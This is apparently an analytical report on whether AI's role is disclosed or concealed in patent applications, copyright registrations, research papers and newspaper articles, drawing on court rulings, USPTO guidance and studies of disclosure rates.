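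Thaler also lost in Britain. The forms for the two 2018 applications there stated, according to Wolters Kluwer, that Thaler was not an inventor. In December 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that Thaler had failed to identify any person as the inventor and that owning DABUS gave Thaler no right to the patents, so it treated the applications as withdrawn. South Africa, which registers patents without examining their merits, granted a patent that names DABUS.

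Neither court investigated whether DABUS had invented anything. IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023) notes that the British judges thought the patent office was right to take Thaler's statements at face value. The applications therefore failed because of what Thaler had written on them. Volpe Koenig's *Occupying the Territory* observes that an applicant in Thaler's position could have named themselves as the inventor. Thaler considers that fraud, and predicted that the courts' approach would "encourage cheating, deceit and so forth".

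Thaler reportedly once left an AI system's role out of a patent. Ryan Abbott, a law professor who later represented Thaler in the British case, wrote in 2016 that an earlier Thaler system, the Creativity Machine, had made an invention for which Thaler received a patent in 1998. The patent named only Thaler. The story depends on Thaler's account of what the machine did, and he has an interest in showing that machines can invent.

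The DABUS rulings stop applicants from naming an AI system as the inventor, but not from mentioning one elsewhere in an application. JD Supra's *UK Supreme Court Rules Against AI Inventorship of Patents* notes that the British court did not rule out people claiming inventions they devise using AI as a "highly sophisticated tool". Most applicants can therefore name themselves honestly and describe the AI they used. This becomes difficult when the AI did so much that the human's claim to be the inventor is doubtful.

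### The 2024 and 2025 guidance

The USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) extended the Pannu test to a person working alone with AI, who had to contribute significantly to every claim. Giving an AI system a problem would not be enough, though constructing a prompt to draw out a particular solution might be. Merely recognising that the output was useful would not necessarily count. Changing the output significantly could count, and in some cases testing it in a successful experiment could too. If no human had contributed enough to a claim, the applicant had to cancel or amend it.

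In November 2025, under a new director, the USPTO withdrew this guidance. It now compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases, and treats them as tools even when they "generate ideas". It applies the Pannu test only between humans. One person working with AI is the inventor if they conceived the invention under the ordinary definition of conception. Examiners must still reject any application that names an AI system as an inventor.

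The 2025 guidance may set a harder test than the 2024 guidance, even though it sounds more generous. Suppose an engineer designs half of a device and an AI system designs the other half. Under the 2024 guidance, the engineer's half could qualify as a significant contribution. Under the 2025 guidance, the test is whether the engineer knew every element of the claimed invention, including the AI's half.

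A lot depends on whether a person can conceive an idea by reading it in an AI system's output. In its 2025 guidance, the USPTO cites an old ruling that inventors may take information from books or conversations with experts, which suggests they might also learn from AI. But in 2024 it cited a ruling that understanding and appreciating someone else's complete invention was not conception. An engineer who gets a finished design from an AI system may therefore have conceived it if courts treat the design like information from a database, but not if they treat it like a finished design from a colleague.

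Rich and Borella (2025), writing on the patent law blog Patent Docs, attribute the new guidance to a change of administration, since the underlying case law has not changed. They expect the patent office to be more willing to grant patents and unlikely to examine inventorship closely. Neither version of the guidance binds the courts, which can still invalidate a patent after the office grants it.

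The two versions create different reasons to hide AI's role. In 2024, an applicant who wrote that a model had designed the invention gave the examiner a reason to ask what the human had done, while one who left the model out benefited from the office's presumption that the named inventors are the true ones. That presumption still applies, but since 2025 applicants have had less to fear from disclosing AI use to an examiner. They still have some reason to leave it out, because a competitor can quote the disclosure in court years later.

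The rules can even require applicants to remove AI from the record. If a foreign application names a person and an AI system as joint inventors, an applicant who wants to keep that filing date in the United States must list only the person on the American form. If the foreign application names AI alone, the USPTO will not recognise the earlier date. Both versions of the guidance contain this rule. Applicants who follow it are not concealing anything, but the American records will show no AI inventors.

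### What applicants have to tell the patent office

A patent applicant has to name the human inventors and explain how to make and use the invention, but does not have to say how the inventors arrived at the idea. An application for a new molecule can therefore describe the molecule's structure, synthesis and effects without mentioning that an AI model proposed it. In most cases, this omission breaks no rule.

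Patent applicants and their lawyers must disclose anything they know that would make the invention unpatentable. In its 2024 guidance, the USPTO gave the example of evidence that AI had made the contribution credited to the named inventor. It said applicants "rarely need to submit information regarding inventorship", but suggested that lawyers ask their clients whether and how they had used AI. The 2025 guidance does not discuss the duty to disclose, but that duty comes from an older regulation, so it survived the withdrawal of the 2024 guidance.

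An applicant who knows that AI conceived the whole invention must therefore report a fact that would defeat the application. If the applicant says nothing, the patent office is unlikely to find out, because the evidence is in the applicant's files.

Wilfully making a false statement in an inventor's declaration is also a crime, and the signer acknowledges that it can lead to a fine, up to five years in prison, or both. If a court finds that an applicant deliberately misled the patent office about something important, which lawyers call inequitable conduct, it can refuse to enforce the whole patent. Both penalties require intent. An applicant who sincerely believed that choosing a model's best suggestion counted as inventing has not lied, although a court could still find the patent invalid.

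### A chemist picks one molecule from a list of 50

Suppose a chemist asks a model for molecules that will block a protein involved in a disease, and the model generates 50 new structures. The chemist rejects most of them as toxic or hard to make, synthesises number 17, finds that it works and decides to patent it unchanged. On the application, the chemist would name themselves as the inventor, sign the declaration, and describe the structure, how to make it and the test results. They could mention the model but would not normally have to.

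The closest official example supports naming a chemist as an inventor when the chemist does more than choose from a model's results. In the USPTO's *Example 2*, a hypothetical that accompanied the 2024 guidance, a professor named Marisa has a colleague run about 20,000 compounds through a model that predicts how strongly each will bind to a cancer-related protein. Marisa picks the six with the highest scores. Naz, a postdoctoral researcher, makes and tests them, and finds that the most promising one also binds to the healthy form of the protein, which could cause side effects. Marisa and Naz then change its structure to fix this. The office considered both of them inventors of the modified molecule, but not the colleague who ran the model or the data scientist who had trained it for general use. The office later withdrew the guidance behind this analysis, and the chemist in the present case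 did not modify anything.

Two older disputes between humans support different answers. In MacMillan v. Moffett, one chemist had already thought of a specific structure, and another was the first to confirm that it was active. The court held that the first chemist was the inventor. In Bergendahl v. Sasai, nobody had previously conceived the active compound, and the researcher who identified it among several structures was the inventor. A challenger would compare the model to the first chemist in MacMillan, because it produced the structure before anyone tested it. The chemist who picked out number 17 would rely on Bergendahl and argue that a model has no mind and cannot conceive anything, so nobody had conceived the compound before then.

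The challenger would most likely be a company the patent owner had sued for infringement. In an American lawsuit, it could demand the chemist's prompts, the model's output, laboratory notebooks and e-mails. Rich and Borella expect challengers to ask whether the human had a definite idea of the complete invention or only a goal that the AI system achieved. The table applies the older cases and the USPTO's example to four versions of the story. No court made these assessments, and the older cases concern human collaborators.

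| What the chemist did | Evidence a challenger would look for | Chemist's claim to be the inventor |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for a drug and took the model's first choice | A prompt that states only a goal, and a patented structure identical to the top result | Weak |
| Chose number 17 using expert knowledge and laboratory tests | The model's ranking, and notes on why the chemist rejected the other 49 | Open to dispute |
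| Changed number 17 to make it safer | The differences between the model's structure and the patented one | Strong |
| Drew the structure first and used the model to check it | A dated drawing from before the first prompt | Strongest |

All four chemists could submit the same application, with the same name, structure and test results. Only their private records would show the difference.

Real projects can be at least as hard to classify. Goldstein and Holman describe a 2025 antibiotic study in which a model generated nearly 30 million candidate structures. After filtering, the researchers made and tested 22, and one, DN1, was highly active against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. The researchers had defined the problem and the criteria for success, but they did not know DN1's structure until the model produced it. Goldstein and Holman offer no opinion on who legally invented it, because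 they lack the researchers' testimony and don't have all the facts.

### Lawyers' advice on record-keeping

Patent lawyers advise companies to keep evidence of what their employees contributed. Rich and Borella recommend sketching or describing an invention before using AI, recording every later change to the AI system's designs, and saving the prompts and responses. Crowell & Moring suggest checking existing patents for inventorship problems and writing claims that each reflect a human contribution. They also advise companies accused of infringement to ask how the patent owner used AI.

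These records could also help an outside investigator reconstruct how people and AI worked together, but companies keep them to defend their patents. An employee who wants to show human conception will carefully write down their own ideas and may say little about the model's. Complete chat logs are harder to slant, but they can also show that the model proposed the molecule first, so a company with a weak case has a reason not to keep them.

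Public records show even less about AI use. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) advises companies to document human contributions and to "avoid naming AI systems in application materials". If this advice covers only the list of inventors, it restates the rule. If it also covers the description of the invention, companies that follow it will keep a detailed account in their own files, but their published patents will not mention AI.

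Companies may also keep quiet about AI because the model's developer could claim a share of the patent. IPWatchdog's *The Real Danger of AI Developers Becoming Unwanted Co-Inventors* (2025) asks whether a developer who trained a model specifically for drug design might be a joint inventor of the molecules it produces. By default, a joint inventor co-owns the patent, and under American law each co-owner can use it without paying the others. The USPTO's 2024 guidance gave this worry some support by saying that someone who trained a system to solve a specific problem could be an inventor. A drug company might therefore prefer not to publish which model it used, even if its own chemist clearly conceived the molecule.

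### Will applicants lie?

In a comment quoted in PC Mag's *US Patent Office* (2025), Mark Lemley, a patent scholar at Stanford Law School, accused the USPTO of ignoring AI's role in conceiving inventions. He suspects that "applicants will lie about who made AI-generated inventions", that the office will let them, and that their patents will run into trouble in court.

Under the 2025 guidance, applicants who use AI as a tool no longer need to lie, because they can truthfully claim to be the inventor and say openly that AI helped. This helps the chemist who modified the molecule or drew it first, but not someone who gave a model a goal and received a finished invention, because the guidance still requires a human to have conceived it. That person can honestly keep the invention secret, publish it without a patent, or do enough further work to have something of their own to claim. Signing the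 declaration anyway is easier, and few patents reach a court where someone might expose the lie. But companies do fight over valuable drug patents, so a lie is most likely to be exposed when the most money is at stake.

Some applicants may mislead the patent office without meaning to. Goldstein and Holman warn that patents may contain "intentionally—or, at best, wishfully—misleading information" about AI's contribution. A chemist who has heard that AI is legally just a tool may sincerely conclude that whoever used the tool must be the inventor. If a court disagrees, the chemist's honest mistake looks the same in the record as a deliberate falsification.

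Goldstein and Holman want Congress to let the owner of an invention apply for a patent without naming any inventor or submitting a declaration. They rejected a simpler change, which would stop courts from invalidating patents because of AI's role, since it might tempt people who had invented nothing to exaggerate their contributions. Their proposal would remove the need for a false statement, but it would not give applicants a reason to disclose AI's role, because an application without inventors would not have to mention AI.

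The case that patent law encourages concealment rests on legal reasoning, predictions and a few anecdotes. Lemley suspected concealment but gave no figures, while Goldstein and Holman drew on court cases and published descriptions of four AI projects. Their arguments show that some applicants have a strong motive to hide AI's role, but not how many hide it. AI detectors would do little to help count them, because a patent attorney usually writes the application.

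### Copyright applicants have to disclose AI material

Copyright applicants have to disclose AI involvement that patent applicants can usually leave out. Guidance issued by the US Copyright Office in March 2023 requires anyone registering a work to disclose AI-generated material unless the amount is trivial. The applicant describes what the human author contributed and excludes the AI-generated parts from the claim. Copyright exists without registration, but the owner of an American work generally has to register it before suing someone for copying it.

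An applicant who discloses AI use therefore gets a narrower right rather than none. In 2022 Kris Kashtanova registered *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with images from the AI image generator Midjourney. The application did not explain this, though Midjourney's name was on the cover. The Copyright Office learned from social media posts how Kashtanova had made the images. In February 2023 it replaced the registration with one that covered the text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual images. Kashtanova had applied before the guidance existed, so the omission is weak evidence of concealment.

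Thaler also applied to register copyright in a picture, naming the Creativity Machine as its author. The Copyright Office refused because no human had created the picture. Goldstein and Holman report that a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2025, relying on the wording of the Copyright Act, and that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2026.

Someone who wrote a novel and used AI for the cover loses little by saying so, because the text remains protected. An illustrator who wants to license AI-generated pictures would lose protection for the pictures themselves, and so has a much stronger reason to claim to have drawn them by hand. If disclosures are missing mostly in cases like the illustrator's, the copyright register will record minor uses of AI but miss works that AI mostly generated.

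Knowingly making a false statement about an important fact in a copyright application can bring a fine of up to $2,500. The larger risk for most owners is that a court will disregard the registration in a lawsuit, which it can do if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the Copyright Office would have refused the application had it known the truth. The US Supreme Court held in Unicolors v. H&M (2022) that an honest mistake about the facts or the law is not grounds for disregarding a registration. An illustrator who misunderstood the AI rule could therefore keep the registration, though it would still not protect the AI-generated pictures. A chemist who made an honest mistake about inventorship could lose the whole patent.

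## How much AI use in research papers goes unreported?

Most researchers must disclose AI use when they submit a paper, whereas patent applicants usually don't have to. In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, ruled that an AI system cannot be an author and that authors must declare its use. Editors reasoned that a program can't take responsibility for a paper, as an author must. Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley and other large publishers then wrote their own versions of these rules.

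Disclosure rules differ in how much detail they require. The ACM, a computing society that runs many conferences, requires authors to disclose AI-generated content "fully" but does not list what a disclosure should contain. *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), an account of a panel of journal editors, describes a much stricter rule that requires authors to name the tool, its version and developer, the date, the purpose and the affected parts of the paper.

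### He and Bu's study of 5,114 journals

He and Bu tested whether such rules change what researchers do. They collected the AI policies of 5,114 journals in the top quarter of their subjects by citations, and the abstracts of 5.2 million papers these journals published between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025, 3,556 of the journals required authors to declare AI use, 27 banned it, and 2 allowed it without a declaration. He and Bu found no AI policy for the other 1,529, about 30%. By October, nearly 800 more journals required a declaration.

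He and Bu then used word frequencies to estimate how much of the abstracts' text came from AI. The estimates rose in journals with and without a policy, and the difference in growth was not statistically significant. Three other detection methods showed the same pattern.

Almost all the policies allow AI for writing, so they gave authors little direct reason to use it less. Having to declare AI use could still have discouraged some authors, since some job applicants in the experiments described earlier gave up AI when they had to disclose it. The lack of any slowdown suggests that few authors feared declaring AI use or that few felt obliged to declare it.

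He and Bu's test compared growth in AI use, so it does not show whether policies make authors more honest. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) nonetheless reported that disclosure rates were similar with and without a policy. He and Bu also examined the full texts of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or 0.1%, declared that AI had helped with the writing. Two-thirds of the 76 appeared in journals with a policy, close to the 70% of journals that have one. Policies may therefore have made little difference to disclosure, but the comparison is rough because some journals publish far more papers than others.

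Disclosure rose from 0.01% of papers in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. He and Bu think the policies may be slowly persuading some researchers to declare their existing AI use.

### What the 40-to-1 ratio compares

He and Bu got their 40-to-1 ratio by dividing the estimated AI content in early 2025 by the disclosure rate of 0.43%, so the estimate must have been about 17%. They describe the ratio as one paper that discloses AI use for every 40 that show signs of it, but the 17% is a share of the pooled text of many abstracts, not of papers. If AI had written a third of the text in half of all papers, the estimate would also be about 17%, but there would be more than 100 papers with AI use for every one that disclosed it.

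The 0.43% is probably too low. He and Bu searched only the methods sections and acknowledgments, but some journals put declarations just before the references or collect them in a cover letter or submission form. They also used only papers that a program could download, most of them open-access. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, which sampled subscription articles too, suggests that this restriction left out many articles from Elsevier, where declarations are most common. If the engineering study's rate of 3.7% for 2025 applied to all fields, the ratio would be less than 5 to 1 instead of 40 to 1.

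Other measures of AI use would raise the ratio. Kyle Siler scored the full texts of 7.3 million articles from four publishers on 228 words that suddenly became more common after 2022. An estimated 57% of the articles from 2025 showed AI influence, up from 12% in 2023. Dividing 57% by 0.43% gives a ratio of more than 130 to 1, but Siler's figure includes articles with only slight traces of AI vocabulary. Biologist Richard She ran the detector Pangram on thousands of biomedical papers from 2025 and found at least one AI-written passage in 12.4% of them, according to Nanyang Technological University's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026).

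Much of the undeclared use may not have broken any rule, because He and Bu's estimate includes polishing, which some journals let authors leave undeclared. He and Bu also did not know when each journal adopted its policy, so some of the papers from 2023 and 2024 may have appeared before their journal had one. The ratio is good evidence that AI use is far more common than published declarations of it, but it can't show how many authors left out a declaration their journal required.

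### What authors declare when a journal asks

Journals that ask every author about AI use provide a better test, because their authors can't say the rule was hard to find. The American Association for Cancer Research, which publishes ten journals, requires authors to disclose AI use when they submit a manuscript. Evanko and Di Natale, who work there, ran the detection study described earlier, in which 23% of abstracts from 2024 probably contained AI-generated text. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) cites a report in Nature that less than 25% of authors had disclosed their use.

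That share seems to come from comparing totals. Among 7,177 manuscripts submitted in the first half of 2025, the detector flagged 36% of the abstracts, and authors disclosed AI use in 9% of all submissions. At most a quarter of the authors with flagged abstracts therefore disclosed AI use, and fewer did if some disclosures came with abstracts that weren't flagged.

The four-to-one gap is far smaller than the one He and Bu found, probably in part because the association counted what authors told the journal rather than what appeared in print. It is also harder to attribute to false positives, because the detector rarely flagged abstracts from before ChatGPT.

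JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, has asked authors since 2023 whether they used AI to create or edit a manuscript. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, counted the answers for 82,829 manuscripts sent to 13 journals. Authors declared AI use in 2.7% of them, and the monthly rate rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025. BMJ Group introduced a similar requirement in April 2024. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues report in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* that 5.7% of the 25,114 submissions to BMJ Group journals over the next seven months disclosed AI use.

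AlFayyad and colleagues compare their 5.7% with surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI. But those surveys asked about researchers' work in general, so someone who used a chatbot for one paper in five would count as a user but would have nothing to declare on the other four. The same caution applies to a 2025 Wiley survey, cited in the engineering study, in which 84% of 2,430 researchers reported using AI in their work.

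In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared detection with disclosure in the same articles. They ran a commercial detector, Originality.AI, on 7,251 articles that JAMA Network Open published between January 2022 and March 2025. It flagged 195, of which only six (3.1%) acknowledged AI help with the writing. But the detector also flagged up to 2.2% of articles in some months before AI writing tools were popular, so a fair number of the 195 may be false alarms. It also missed nine of the 15 articles that acknowledged AI help with the writing, perhaps because they contained too little AI text to reach its 10% threshold.

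Wolfrath and colleagues counted 15 acknowledgments of AI use among 7,251 articles, or about 0.2%, yet Perlis and colleagues found that authors declared AI use in 4.1% of submissions to the same journal. Part of the difference arises because about half of the articles appeared before the journal began asking about AI use, and because Wolfrath and colleagues did not count its use for tasks such as coding. The rest could be because editors rejected manuscripts with declarations more often, or because some declarations never reached the published article. A reader who later finds an error in an article would not see a declaration that stayed in the submission system.

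Computer scientists disclose AI use far more often. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* covers two conferences, ICLR and EMNLP. ICLR encouraged authors to add a separate section on AI, and 64% of submissions had a statement. EMNLP let authors answer in a checklist or in the text, and 40% of accepted papers disclosed AI use.

| Papers | How authors could declare AI use | Share that did |
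|---|---|---|
| Leading journals in all fields, early 2025 | Methods or acknowledgments | 0.43% |
| Engineering articles from Wiley, 2025 | In the article | 1.4% |
| Engineering articles from Elsevier, 2025 | Separate declaration in the article | 7.0% |
| Submissions to JAMA Network, May 2025 | Question to every author | 4.2% |
| Submissions to BMJ Group, April to November 2024 | Question to every author | 5.7% |
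| Submissions to cancer journals, early 2025 | Mandatory disclosure to the journal | 9% |
| Accepted papers at EMNLP 2025 | Checklist or text | 40% |
| Submissions to ICLR 2026 | Separate section in the paper | 64% |

Asking for a separate declaration seems to increase disclosure, since Elsevier's engineering authors made one five times as often as Wiley's. But it does not explain why computer scientists disclose so much more than medical researchers who face a mandatory question. Computer scientists probably use AI more, and they also seem more comfortable admitting it.

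### Why authors stay silent

Avi Staiman, who says he has trained more than 30,000 researchers to use AI responsibly, often asks them why they don't report using it. In The Scholarly Kitchen, a publishing blog, he writes that the main reason is fear. Several editors and reviewers read a manuscript, and any one of them who dislikes AI can recommend rejection. Researchers trust their own judgement about AI but not their colleagues', which Staiman compares to drivers deciding they are fit to drive after a few drinks.

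Staiman also owns a company that edits and translates papers, and reports a surge in customers asking it to "de-AI" text that AI has written or translated. These customers are paying to have the evidence removed, so they aren't just confused about a form or too busy to fill it in. Some may have broken no rule but fear that a detector will get them into trouble, while others may be hiding AI use they should have declared. Staiman gives no figures, and people who attend a course or hire an editing company are not a random sample of researchers.

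Their fear has some basis. Evanko and Di Natale found that manuscripts with AI-generated text were much more likely to be rejected before peer review. But editors may have rejected them because they were worse papers, and the study compared manuscripts by detected AI use rather than disclosed use. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* warns of another risk, that declaring help with translation may reveal to anonymous reviewers that the author is not a native English speaker, and recommends hiding such statements during review.

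Unclear rules are a more innocent explanation. Only 35 of the 65 leading computer-science conferences in that study had a disclosure policy. When the researchers asked 109 computer scientists how necessary disclosure was for 21 tasks, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), the answers varied widely. Creating synthetic data averaged 4.02 and proposing hypotheses 3.54, while editing a paper for readability averaged below 2.5. Respondents also thought disclosure was less necessary when a person closely supervised the AI. Two honest authors who used AI in the same way could therefore disagree about whether to disclose it.

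The same study cites a survey of 777 researchers by Yusuf and colleagues (2025), who identified two possible reasons for not reporting AI use. Researchers may decide for themselves that their use was appropriate, or they may regard AI as too normal to mention. Staiman heard similar reasons, including from one researcher who declared AI use only for tasks they could not have done alone. Others may not notice that they are using AI, because Microsoft and other companies have built it into search, e-mail and word processors.

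Of the ICLR statements, 96.5% mention editing, 16.1% mention code and 2.1% mention synthetic data. Authors evidently report editing when a conference gives them a place to do so, which is evidence against the idea that they stay silent mainly because they think editing doesn't count. That belief may still keep them quiet where nobody asks, but it doesn't easily explain silence at JAMA Network, whose question mentions editing explicitly.

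The ICLR figures are also consistent with authors admitting to the least embarrassing use and leaving out the rest. Almost half of the statements list tasks for which the authors did *not* use AI, although the survey respondents considered this the least necessary detail. Authors who add it may be trying to limit the damage to their reputation. But most of them may have used AI only for editing, and the statements alone can't show whether they did.

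Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, describes how fear and vague rules can together lead authors to understate their AI use. An author who developed an argument in long conversations with a chatbot, then rewrote every sentence, can call this "minimal editorial support" without quite lying. The author can easily remember the early conversations as preparation, or make a comparison with an imagined colleague who accepts whatever the chatbot produces. Loi argues that the temptation grows with the importance of the paper, because a disclosure stays attached to it throughout the author's career. If so, disclosures would be missing most often from the papers that other researchers rely on most. Loi offers no data for this, but it could be checked by comparing disclosure rates in papers that later became highly cited with rates in papers that did not.

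The researchers He and Bu described authors' reluctance to disclose AI use as a "cautious approach". In Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, calls it "a lie" and likens it to hiding a conflict of interest. That is fair to a researcher who had ChatGPT draft a discussion section and then answered "no" to JAMA Network's question about AI use, but not to one whose journal exempted light editing or had no policy. Glynn wants publishers to drop exemptions for "light editing" because nobody can say where it ends. Dropping them would also make it easier to tell authors who lie from those who are confused about the rules.

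Authors also know that journals seldom check. After the cancer journals banned AI from peer review in late 2023, the number of flagged reviews dropped but soon began to rise again, and by 2024 the detector flagged 4.8% of reviews. Some penalties for authors are now severe. arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, bans scientists for a year if their papers contain invented references or other obvious AI output, according to Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026). But an author who removes these visible traces and doesn't disclose the AI use is unlikely to be banned.

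Confusion probably explains much of the nondisclosure in journals with vague rules, but it cannot easily explain a four-to-one gap where disclosure is mandatory. Fear and weak enforcement are harder to separate, because researchers have reason to hide AI use only when they expect disclosure to hurt them and discovery to be unlikely. A journal could test for fear by promising a random half of its authors that editors and reviewers would not see their declarations until after a decision. If that half declared more AI use, some in the other half must have been hiding theirs.

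### A conference that required AI authors

In October 2025 a group based mostly at Stanford University held Agents4Science, an online conference at which every paper had to have an AI system as its first author. In *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025), the organisers argue that existing norms "incentivize researchers to hide or minimize AI's contributions". Their rules reversed that incentive. Agents4Science's *AI Capabilities* explains that the AI had to do most of the work, including the coding and writing, while people could act as advisers.

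Authors also had to record how much of the work humans and AI had done at each of four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the results, and writing. For each stage, they chose one of four categories: at least 95% human, mostly human, mostly AI, or at least 95% AI. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 253 complete submissions, of which the organisers accepted 48.

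Authors credited AI with at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of submissions, and with most of the work at every stage in 56.7%. In the other 43.3%, they reported that people had done most of the work in at least one stage, usually developing the hypothesis or designing the experiments. The conference required AI to lead the research, so these authors had no obvious reason to understate its role, which makes their answers more believable than a similar statement in an ordinary journal.

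There is more reason to doubt the high figures, because the percentages are authors' own estimates and someone who had done most of a project by hand could take part only by crediting the AI with that work. Bianchi and colleagues note that fully AI-driven work made up only 14.9% of accepted papers, and suggest that better papers involved more human guidance. The 14.9% is about seven papers, so the difference from 23.3% could easily be chance.

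Although the authors disclosed AI's role at each stage, an automated check flagged at least one possibly invented reference in more than half of the submissions. But anyone investigating a bad reference could use the disclosures to see whether AI had done most of the writing.

### Tracing an invented citation or a faulty analysis

Investigators of ordinary papers rarely have such a record. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers against large databases of published research. Some references have always failed to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, but the rate was stable until late 2022 and then climbed. The researchers attribute the excess to AI and estimate that the four collections they studied gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with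 unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

This method shows that AI invented many references but not which ones. An editor who finds one nonexistent title in a list of 60 needs to know whether the author mistyped it or a chatbot supplied it. A typing error is little evidence about the other 59, but if a chatbot compiled the list, the editor needs to check every entry and the claims it supports. The genuine references in such papers tended to cite already prominent authors, which suggests to Zhao and colleagues that AI chose some of those too.

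Faulty analyses are harder to trace than faulty references, because anyone can look up a reference but few readers can rerun a study. Suppose one version of a model often mishandled missing answers when it wrote code to analyse surveys. To find the affected papers, journals would need to know which authors used that version and what they used it for. Most of the ICLR statements are about editing, so statements like those would not help.

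Even the name and version of the model may not be enough. Mark Glickman, an editor quoted in *Generative AI in Publishing*, pointed out that authors may try several models and keep the output they prefer. If a treatment has no effect and a researcher runs ten independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one will seem to show an effect is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40.$$

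Ten models analysing the same data would not be independent, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be well above the 5% that the published paper implies. A reader can correct for this only if the author also reports the other nine analyses.

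## How often do newspapers tell readers that AI wrote the text?

Many journals now ask authors about AI use, and some print the answer. Newspapers have no standard way to disclose it, so readers usually have only the byline to go on. Russell and colleagues collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram, an AI detector, labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 4.0% mixed, so it attributed at least some text to AI in about 9% of them.

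### Where the AI text appeared

Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000 but only 1.7% at larger ones. Russell and colleagues suggest this is because local papers have fewer resources and national papers have stricter editors. But the median newspaper's rate was 2.9% among the smaller papers and 1.8% among the 24 larger ones, so a minority of small papers accounts for much of the gap. The researchers had circulation figures for only about half of the papers, and most dated from 2019.

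According to Maryland Today's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*, the detection tool Pangram flagged AI use in 20.9% of articles at papers owned by Boone Newsmedia, 13.4% at Advance Publications' papers, and less than 1% at Hearst's. Advance used AI heavily for weather reports, while Boone's papers used it across many subjects.

That summer Pangram flagged AI text in 4.6% of opinion pieces in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, compared with 0.7% of their news articles. Most of the flagged pieces came from occasional contributors such as politicians, executives and scientists. The rate for veteran columnists was below 0.5%.

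Russell and colleagues then checked flagged articles for disclosures by hand. In the first version of the audit, they found disclosures in five of 100 articles, as described earlier. They later enlarged the sample to 200 articles, each from a different newspaper, and found disclosures in seven, or 3.5%. Given the sample size, the true rate is probably between 1.7% and 7%.

The researchers also traced the work of ten reporters, nearly all of them veterans, who each had at least three flagged articles. Pangram flagged almost nothing they wrote before ChatGPT's release and 40% of their articles from 2025. None of the ten told readers about using AI. The researchers e-mailed those with public addresses, and none replied. The researchers picked these ten because of their flagged articles, so the 40% can't be applied to reporters in general.

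The researchers checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written, and found at least one false or invented claim in 41 of the AI articles and five of the human ones. The Advocate-Messenger, a local paper, reported in a flagged article about its own history that it printed five days a week. It actually printed twice a week. In another paper's report on a Board of Commissioners meeting, most quotations did not match the transcript. AI may not have caused the whole difference, because a newsroom with too few editors might both use AI more and check its articles less. But a reader who knew that AI had written an article would have good reason to check its quotations.

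### Does it matter that the detector's makers helped write the study?

Four of the audit's eight authors work for Pangram, including Bradley Emi, one of its founders. The company sells AI detection, so it benefits when people believe that undisclosed AI writing is common. Pangram itself estimates that its detector wrongly flags only about one human-written news article in 100,000.

The audit contains a more cautious estimate of Pangram's error rate. Pangram flagged five (0.1%) of the 5,029 opinion pieces that the three national papers published before December 2022. If it made mistakes at that rate across all 186,507 articles, about 187 of its 17,059 flags would be wrong, or roughly 1%. The company's involvement is therefore a weak reason to doubt the 9% figure.

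False positives matter more where AI use is rare. Among news articles in the three national papers, a 0.1% false positive rate would account for about one in seven flags. Opinion pieces in those papers were flagged 6.4 times as often as news articles, and correcting for false positives would raise that ratio to about 7.3.

The researchers also ran the rival detector GPTZero on 1,000 of the articles. It agreed with Pangram on 490 of the 500 that Pangram considered human, but on only 392 of the 500 that Pangram considered AI-generated. Applied to the full collection, leaving out the mixed articles, those rates imply that GPTZero would flag

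$$0.784 \times 5.2\% + 0.02 \times 90.9\% \approx 5.9\%$$

of all articles, against Pangram's 5.2%. The two products would give similar totals while disagreeing about many individual articles. The finding on disclosure survives that disagreement too. If a fifth of the 200 articles in the manual check were really human-written, seven disclosures among the other 160 would still be only 4.4%.

The "mixed" labels are a more serious limitation. Pangram gave them to 43% of the flagged articles, and the reporters of some of those articles may have used AI only for editing that their newspaper allowed without disclosure.

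### A label on the article or a notice elsewhere

Some newspapers don't label AI use on the article but explain it elsewhere on the site. Of the 200 newspapers in the manual check, 12 had a public policy that allowed AI, two had one that banned it, and 186 had none that the researchers could find. Seven of the 200 articles disclosed AI use. Even if none of those seven came from the 12 papers that allowed AI, 181 articles would still have had neither a label nor a policy telling readers that AI might be involved.

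Even a short label can be informative. Tobitt (2025), in *Study claims 9% of US newspaper articles at least partly AI generated*, quotes one from a weather story on PennLive, an Advance site: "Generative AI was used to produce an initial draft of this story". The label adds that staff reviewed and edited it. An investigator who found a mistake in the forecast would know to check both the AI draft and the editing.

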